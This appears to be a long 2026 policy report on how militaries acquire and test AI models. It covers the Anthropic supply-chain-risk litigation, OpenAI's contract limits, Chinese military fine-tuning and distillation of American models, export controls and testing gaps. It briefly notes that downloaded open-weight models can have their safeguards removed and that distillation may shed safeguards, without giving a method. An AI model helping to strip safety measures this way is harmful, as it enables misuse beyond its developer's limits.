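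OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA would not use its services, but the new wording the company published does not include this promise, so it is unclear whether the contract does. The promise also may not cover intelligence staff in a combatant command, and the contract's clause on "intelligence activities" suggests that the parties expected some intelligence work.

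Amodei was the harshest critic. In an internal memo, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public was "just straight up lies". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memo to 27 February, so he was judging the deal before the surveillance addition. Anthropic had turned down earlier drafts from the department because it did not believe that its two limits would hold under them.

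A more general objection to "lawful use" terms is that the government can change the law or its own policies after signing. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models must stay within today's standards even if the rules change. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for its rules on testing, but it gives no dates for the other laws and refers only to "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives". If the department relaxed the testing rules, OpenAI could argue from the date that the old ones still applied. Its argument would be weaker for an undated directive, unless an unpublished clause also fixes that directive's version.

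OpenAI could end the contract over a breach, but Americans whom the department wrongly monitored probably could not enforce the clause themselves, because they are not parties to the contract.

### Google and xAI

Neither Google nor xAI has published its terms for classified work. Even if Google's April 2026 agreement lists forbidden uses, the company reportedly has no veto over what the government does, so it appears unable to stop them.

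xAI seems to have accepted the department's terms first. A senior official told Axios in February that one developer was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. The company did not respond to Axios. The outlet also reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use, without explaining which ones.

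A supplier can also limit its role by choosing which projects to bid for. In the department's contest for autonomous drone software, OpenAI offered only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. xAI was the only frontier developer to bid for the software itself. A company that declines a project doesn't need to monitor anyone to enforce its decision. But it can't prevent a customer from doing similar work with a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

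### From the Maduro raid to the blacklisting

The negotiations grew more tense after US forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The department claims an Anthropic executive later questioned this use. Anthropic denies raising concerns, according to Axios.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to sabotage. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second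 treats it as essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

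Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael messaged Amodei about new contract language, saying "I think we are very close here." Officials who really expected a company to sabotage its software would probably not keep negotiating to buy more of it.

On 9 March Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two laws and Congress had assigned review under each to a different court. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply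 in wartime.

### The two laws

Both laws let the defense secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor if the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws differ in whom they cover and what that person must be likely to do.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
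| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | To do the same, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | The department's national security systems | Information technology more broadly, including products in which it is only incidental |
| Court | Ordinary federal district courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
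| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |

Section 4713 has a broader reach, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Under the law, the department must normally notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but can postpone these steps in an urgent case.

### The August ruling

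Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In an assessment, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in a post, Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". For two years, Anthropic's limits had not troubled the department, and in that time it gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

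She also relied on the department's admission, in the government's filings, that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance, regardless of what the contract allowed. Accepting "all lawful uses" in February would therefore not have removed the supposed risk, which weakens the claim that the dispute was only about that term.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252 and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. Reuters reported that she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

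### The September ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and government users had run into such refusals. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

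The case depended largely on the meanings of two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that section 4713 was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority gave the verbs their broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it, so a company can do both openly and with good intentions. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

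The majority also answered Anthropic's evidence that it could not switch off an installed model. The majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. This is a better argument than the "kill switch" argument, because a military that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones.

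The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces their reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and it excluded the company only when he rejected the contract term.

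The timing can't settle which court was right, because Amodei's published statement was both the refusal of the term and the criticism. Lin asked whether the government had proved that it would have done the same without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic had proved that the speech was the cause. The complaints about the press in Michael's assessment support Lin's view, and the years in which the government tolerated Anthropic's advocacy support the majority's. The rulings conflict less on the statutes, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

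Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of section 4713 and did not address the free speech question. She noted that "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions. Judges often interpret the last, general word of such a list in light of the others, and she concluded that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that states its limits in a contract is acting openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

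Her reading fits the law's purpose better. On the majority's reading, almost any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests "manipulates" it to "deny" a function. That could include OpenAI, whose safety stack may be able to block requests, yet the department signed with OpenAI. So the definition doesn't separate safe suppliers from dangerous ones, and the outcome depends mostly on the secretary's judgement of what national security requires. Frazier similarly argues that Congress's own statements about the law point to narrower threats than the court's dictionary definitions do (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

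The majority answered that judges are badly placed to second-guess such decisions. "In our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks, Katsas wrote (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Reuters, he took seriously the prospect of a heavily restricted model shutting down during an operation. The danger is real, but the department could have avoided it by replacing Claude, without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

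### After the September ruling

The label still bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on its contracts. Since Lin blocked Hegseth's wider order, the label does not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers. The rule is less clear for tools that contractors use internally. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley. That assurance did not cover section 4713, the broader law and the one still in force against Anthropic.

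Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reported in July that different agencies, and even offices within one agency, were asking contractors to sign materially different statements that they did not use Claude. A cautious contractor may respond by dropping Claude altogether, which would give the label some of the effect that Judge Lin had forbidden. Anthropic told her court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

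On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

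The ruling already makes limits harder to enforce. OpenAI can end its contract if the department breaks the terms, but a company that did so during a military operation would give the department much the same grounds for a designation that it had against Anthropic. OpenAI's executives would have to weigh objecting to one use of a model against losing all the company's defence contracts.

### Who should set the limits?

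The argument for leaving the decision to the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the department. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, also argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department.

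Another reason is that limits vary between suppliers and over time. A headquarters that used models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would need to know which list applied to which task. Meta and OpenAI banned military use until 2024, and a company that can relax its rules for commercial reasons, which are poor grounds for doing so, could also tighten them on poor grounds.

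But accountability depends on people knowing what the government does. Voters can't punish officials for a secret surveillance programme, and few members of Congress see its details. The government's position is also weaker than it seems, because sellers ordinarily set terms. Since the department could refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, as it eventually did, it did not also need the power to punish the company.

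Developers also know things about their models that customers don't. In an email to Michael, Amodei said the limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. This is a good argument for the limit on autonomous weapons, where the main question is whether the model works. It is a weaker argument for the limit on surveillance, because a developer knows no more than anyone else about how much privacy Americans should give up for security, though it may still refuse to take part.

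The greater weakness of suppliers' limits is that they last only while the customer has no good alternative. A limit that depends on one company's technical lead could disappear within months. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and its classified work had moved to other companies' models by early October. But the government seems to have been willing to negotiate on its principle when it badly needed a product, since the White House reportedly accepted a surveillance limit on the NSA's use of Mythos.

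Unlike a supplier's limits, a statute would bind the department whichever model it used, including open-weight models, which come with no supplier who could object. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, or require a person to approve each target that a model proposes. Courts could enforce these rules, and the public could read them. According to OpenAI, the department said that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, a clear ban on such surveillance would interfere little with the military's work.

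Legislation is slow, and a rule written for today's models may fit badly in two years. Congress also tends to leave the details to the department. Its defence act for fiscal 2026, for example, requires a team to develop frameworks, including one for buying AI models in line with ethical principles. Lee and colleagues expect the department to favour speed and fewer constraints when it does this. A useful law would have to state the limit itself and require records that show whether officials obeyed it.

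The surveillance limit belongs in a statute, because it concerns the rights of people who never agreed to any contract. Reliability changes with every model, so a developer's warning that its product isn't ready for a particular use should carry some weight in the meantime. A developer is less likely to give such a warning if the customer can treat it as a threat to national security.

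## How do militaries outside the United States obtain models?

Few countries have a developer of frontier models, so most armed forces that want such a model must buy it from a company that answers to another government, or download open weights and do much of the work themselves. France has an agreement with a domestic developer, Mistral AI. Britain and NATO have ordered cloud systems from Google that will run on their own territory with no outside connection. China's military asks contractors to build systems around Chinese open-weight models, and some of its researchers earlier experimented with Meta's Llama. The evidence is thinner than for the United States because it consists mostly of press releases, research papers and requests for bids.

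### France and Mistral

AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral in March 2025, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. A three-year framework agreement, which AMIAD oversees, followed in December. It includes foundation models, AI assistants and tools for extracting information from documents, which the ministry can run on its own premises or in a private cloud, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reported that the agreement covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, and the navy's hydrographic service.

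According to Marchandon, Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, so the ministry could have used those without a contract. The agreement presumably also gives the ministry access to Mistral's closed models and engineers.

A framework agreement sets the terms on which offices can place orders, so it doesn't show how much they have ordered. It is also unclear which Mistral models the forces use and whether any run on classified networks.

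### Google's clouds for Britain, NATO and Australia

In September 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence awarded Google Cloud a £400 million contract for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025) reported that Google would hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology. Google Cloud (2025) says the system keeps the ministry's critical data on British territory and under the ministry's direct control, and will let the ministry use Google's "advanced AI and machine learning tools".

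NATO's communications agency chose the same product that November for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. Google Cloud (2025) gives the contract's value only as "multi-million-dollar". In December, Australia signed a multi-year deed with Google for air-gapped cloud services with "ongoing upgrades", according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). The deed is a standing offer, which normally lets a department place orders without committing it to a particular amount.

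None of these customers is publicly known to be running Gemini in its Google cloud. They could probably add it, since a Google vice president announced in April that the company was bringing Gemini to Distributed Cloud (Sambi, 2026). It is also unclear how much access Google's British team will have to the ministry's servers.

Suppliers often call such installations "sovereign". Breaking Defense (2025) explains that in a sovereign cloud, the data centre is in the customer's country and a local partner firm often operates it. Keeping the data there makes it harder for a foreign government to seize. Who employs the people with administrator passwords matters just as much, and in Britain's case at least some of the people managing the technology will work for Google.

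### If the supplier's government orders it to stop

The US government could cut off an allied military that relies on an American model, perhaps during a dispute over trade or over a war that the United States opposes. It showed how quickly it can act against a developer in June 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No American supplier is publicly known to have been ordered to cut off an allied military's AI, so the effects in the table are inferred from how each arrangement works.

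| Arrangement | What would stop at once | What would continue | What could run short later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service hosted by a US company | All access | Nothing | Not applicable |
| US model in a national air-gapped cloud | New versions and the supplier's help | The installed model | Spare hardware, security fixes and possibly the licence |
| Domestic developer's model | Nothing directly | The model, its updates and the developer's help | Foreign chips |
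| Downloaded open weights | Any help from the developer | The model, and the freedom to modify it | Foreign chips, and new versions if the developer stops publishing them |

Google Cloud advertises "survivability" as a benefit of its locally managed clouds. The claim is reasonable for a model already running on an isolated server, but Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version, so the customer might be unable to replace broken parts.

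The model would probably become outdated before the shortage of parts became serious. If 5% of the remaining servers failed each year and nobody could replace them, the site would still have 86% of its capacity after three years (0.95³). But if American open-weight models stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, the gap Raschka calculated, anyone could download a model as good as the frozen one after about six months.

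Open weights therefore limit the damage from a cut-off. An ally with enough chips and trained staff could switch to an open-weight model and stay roughly six months behind countries that still had the best closed ones. An ally that had let Google's staff do all the work would have nobody to install and test the replacement. This fallback also depends on American companies continuing to publish strong models.

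Chinese models were only about three months behind, but an ally that chose them would depend on Beijing for new versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

France's arrangement with Mistral better protects its access to models from American orders, because Washington can't directly order Mistral to stop serving the French army. France still depends on American companies for the leading AI chips, so keeping a stock of spare chips might add as much security as another clause in the contract.

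### Chinese military research on American models

Few official documents describe allied forces using downloaded open weights, but there is a lot of evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The earliest well-known case is ChatBIT, which was built on Llama, an American model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Their June 2024 paper on ChatBIT did not say whether the PLA had put it into service.

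The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two automatic scores that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls ChatBIT a powerful model on this basis. However, training on military dialogue could teach a model the expected phrasing without making its facts more reliable.

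Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the work had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because the Chinese researchers were building on Meta's original training and so needed far less data. But ChatBIT's training set was still small compared with the 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs that EdgeRunner AI used for its US military model.

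Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Cheung describes Chinese military and security researchers' use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is a small number. Only A and B need training. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, d is 5,120, so a typical square matrix holds about 26.2 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920, or 0.3% as many. A small laboratory can afford this, and Meta has no technical means of noticing it.

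Other researchers worked on problems closer to combat. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made split-second adjustments. The combination raised the score for jamming strategy by about 25–31%, but only in a simulation. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker, studied using Llama 2 to control imaginary troops in training exercises. These papers show that Chinese defence researchers could adapt the model despite Meta's ban, but not that any military unit used the results.

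### Learning from closed models

Chinese military researchers have also drawn on American models whose weights they don't have. They used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject for an article that AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside Chinese military networks.

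The researchers were using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to build a replacement for it. They said outside models were unsuitable for classified information, but Reuters describes the code they gave GPT-3.5 as sensitive military source code. They may have sent only unclassified parts of it, or accepted the risk.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media. Some other cases have less to do with American companies, such as a project at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on drones. Reuters doesn't connect that project to any American model, so the total of 80 documents is not a count of copied models.

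Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also said that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond. The Chinese developer Moonshot denied a US government accusation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation. China's government says American firms use similar practices.

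### What the PLA has asked to buy

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The paper notes that the requests don't show whether anyone delivered a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it.

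DeepSeek became prominent in Chinese military procurement notices in 2025, after its models attracted worldwide attention. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that specified tools based on its models. Reuters counted only about a dozen PLA-linked tenders that year, according to Taiwan News (2025), probably because it searched a different set of documents. Both counts are tiny compared with the around 25,000 notices posted on the procurement platform each day, although those notices cover everything the PLA buys there.

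The 2025 examples in the table come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from the November 2026 House report, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network, with local adaptation |
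| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range (a practice network) with "intelligent attack" functions |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
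| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and agents on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions |

Most of these tasks have close equivalents in the US military's use of AI. The requirement for "intelligent penetration" is worded identically in the two cyber range notices. The notices could cover stages of one project or reuse a standard text, so they aren't good evidence of two separate systems.

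The request for sixteen H100s suggests more than ordinary use of the two models. At 16 bits per parameter, they need 204 gigabytes together, which fits on three of these chips. The laboratory may have wanted the other thirteen for fine-tuning or for the physical modelling itself. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own larger model. If so, a PLA laboratory was still planning to use Meta's work in 2025.

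Any contractor can download DeepSeek's weights, so a notice that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company sold anything to the PLA or even knew about the project. Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its servers mainly around Huawei's processors and is cleared for classified projects. An award is stronger evidence than a request because someone has agreed to do the work, but the system may still fail or arrive late.

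Zhipu may have closer ties to the military. People associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the House report. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they don't say what anyone discussed.

### Evidence of actual use

The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Cheung and Lau note that a senior designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team at a state-owned aircraft institute used DeepSeek in its research. These reports make everyday use in offices and laboratories very likely.

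There is no public evidence that the PLA has used these models in combat or live cyber operations. The House committees had classified briefings and a political interest in showing the danger, but they did not publicly identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in 2025 but could not establish that the PLA's suppliers had built all the products, according to The Jerusalem Post. The PLA is unlikely to announce its operations, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that no such use has happened.

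In papers that Cheung and Lau cite, some Chinese military researchers warn that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles and that V3 sometimes suggests over-aggressive target assignments. Others complain that response times are unsteady when the network is under strain and that tests use too few samples. An American officer might raise the same objections to using a language model for targeting.

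These papers describe older models, and newer ones are more capable. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic announced that model. The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is not much shorter than six, but Zhipu's model matters more to the PLA than the lag suggests, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, whereas any PLA unit with enough chips can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards.

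### What export law can reach

The US government has tried to control closed weights directly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a licensing category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

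The US government can probably still restrict exports of closed models. It used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year after it had stopped enforcing the 2025 rule, so it evidently believed it had other powers over particular models. But there is no longer a general licensing requirement written for closed weights.

The 2025 rule did not cover published weights, and US export controls generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. A ban on publishing the weights of future American models could keep them from the PLA, but it would not remove the copies of Llama that Chinese laboratories already have or affect weights that Chinese companies publish. Distillation is just as hard to control through rules on weights, because the researchers collect only a model's output. Developers have to rely on watching for suspicious use and closing accounts.

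Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. In May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. But a Chinese company could instead rent time on someone else's machines, for example in Southeast Asia. In November, BIS (2026) said its new rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

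The November rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

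The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated for each chip as:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. On the assumptions used earlier for GenAI.mil, those servers could handle ordinary chat for about 1.7 million daily users. The rule is thus aimed at companies that need thousands of chips to train large models, and a customer that only runs a finished model could stay below the limit.

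The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might also try to spread its work across unconnected sites. This would make training a large model awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter much less when using a model to answer questions.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that restrictions on computing still weaken the PLA because it adopts models from China's commercial laboratories, which build the country's best. Anything that slows the laboratories therefore also slows the military. They also found that the PLA was interested in renting American chips itself. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster and required a supplier that could provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 chips.

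Their argument is convincing for future models, but it applies less to many of the notices, because existing models can already handle the office work, translation and medical records they describe. The PLA can also run models on Huawei's chips, even if those chips are less suitable for training. The Trump administration weakened its own case in December 2025 by opening a way for NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to China under licence, because a Chinese laboratory that can buy H200s at home has less need to rent chips abroad.

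## Who tests and checks the models that militaries receive?

An official of the US Defense Department has to accept the security risk of an AI system before staff can use it. No rule requires the department to test whether a chatbot's answers are reliable, because its manual for testing AI under realistic conditions excludes generative models such as Claude and ChatGPT. The department may test them anyway, but it has published no results. Outsiders have to rely on experiments with public models and on disclosure laws that mostly don't cover military versions.

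### Security approval and fitness for a task

An authorisation to operate is a decision about security, so the official who signs it doesn't have to check whether the model's answers are right. A model could meet every security requirement for a secret network and still give an artillery officer the wrong coordinates.

The Department of Defense tests systems in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers compare the system with its requirements while they build it. In operational testing, typical users try it in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do operational testing for AI. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set that the developers never see, with realistic scenarios and some faulty inputs. They must also examine how the model works with the rest of the system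 and with the people who use it.

However, the manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a program that recognises tanks in drone footage, but not a language model that summarises reports about tanks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Both would suit language models, but the guidebook is about developmental testing of autonomous systems.

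### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the department buys them. Testers must rigorously check the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After later changes, they must confirm that critical safety features still work.

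These measures have to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as intended. The previous version required them to "ensure" it. Paul Scharre (2023) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how complex software will behave in untested situations.

The rule covers both weapons that choose their own targets and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find possible targets, point them out and rank the selected ones. Claude reportedly did similar work inside Maven. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it uses the definition in the department's dictionary, where a weapon system is one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed for self-sufficiency.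 A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment. The opposite argument seems easier to make, because a ship can fire a missile without Maven, using coordinates from any source.

| System | Testing rule in Directive 3000.09 | Operational test manual for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that recognises and attacks targets by itself | Applies | Applies |
| Drone swarm that takes orders through a language model | Applies to the whole weapon | Excludes the language model |
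| Language model that ranks targets in a planning system | Unclear; probably doesn't apply | Excludes it |
| Language model that attacks computer networks | Doesn't apply, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities | Excludes it |
| Chatbot for reports and planning documents | Doesn't apply | Excludes it |

The exclusion of cyber capabilities means that the NSA's reported use of Mythos in offensive operations falls outside the directive.

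The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. A new version could settle whether targeting software counts as an autonomous weapon, but agreement may be hard to reach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

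### The cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026, about half the original number. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, which is more than the office had.

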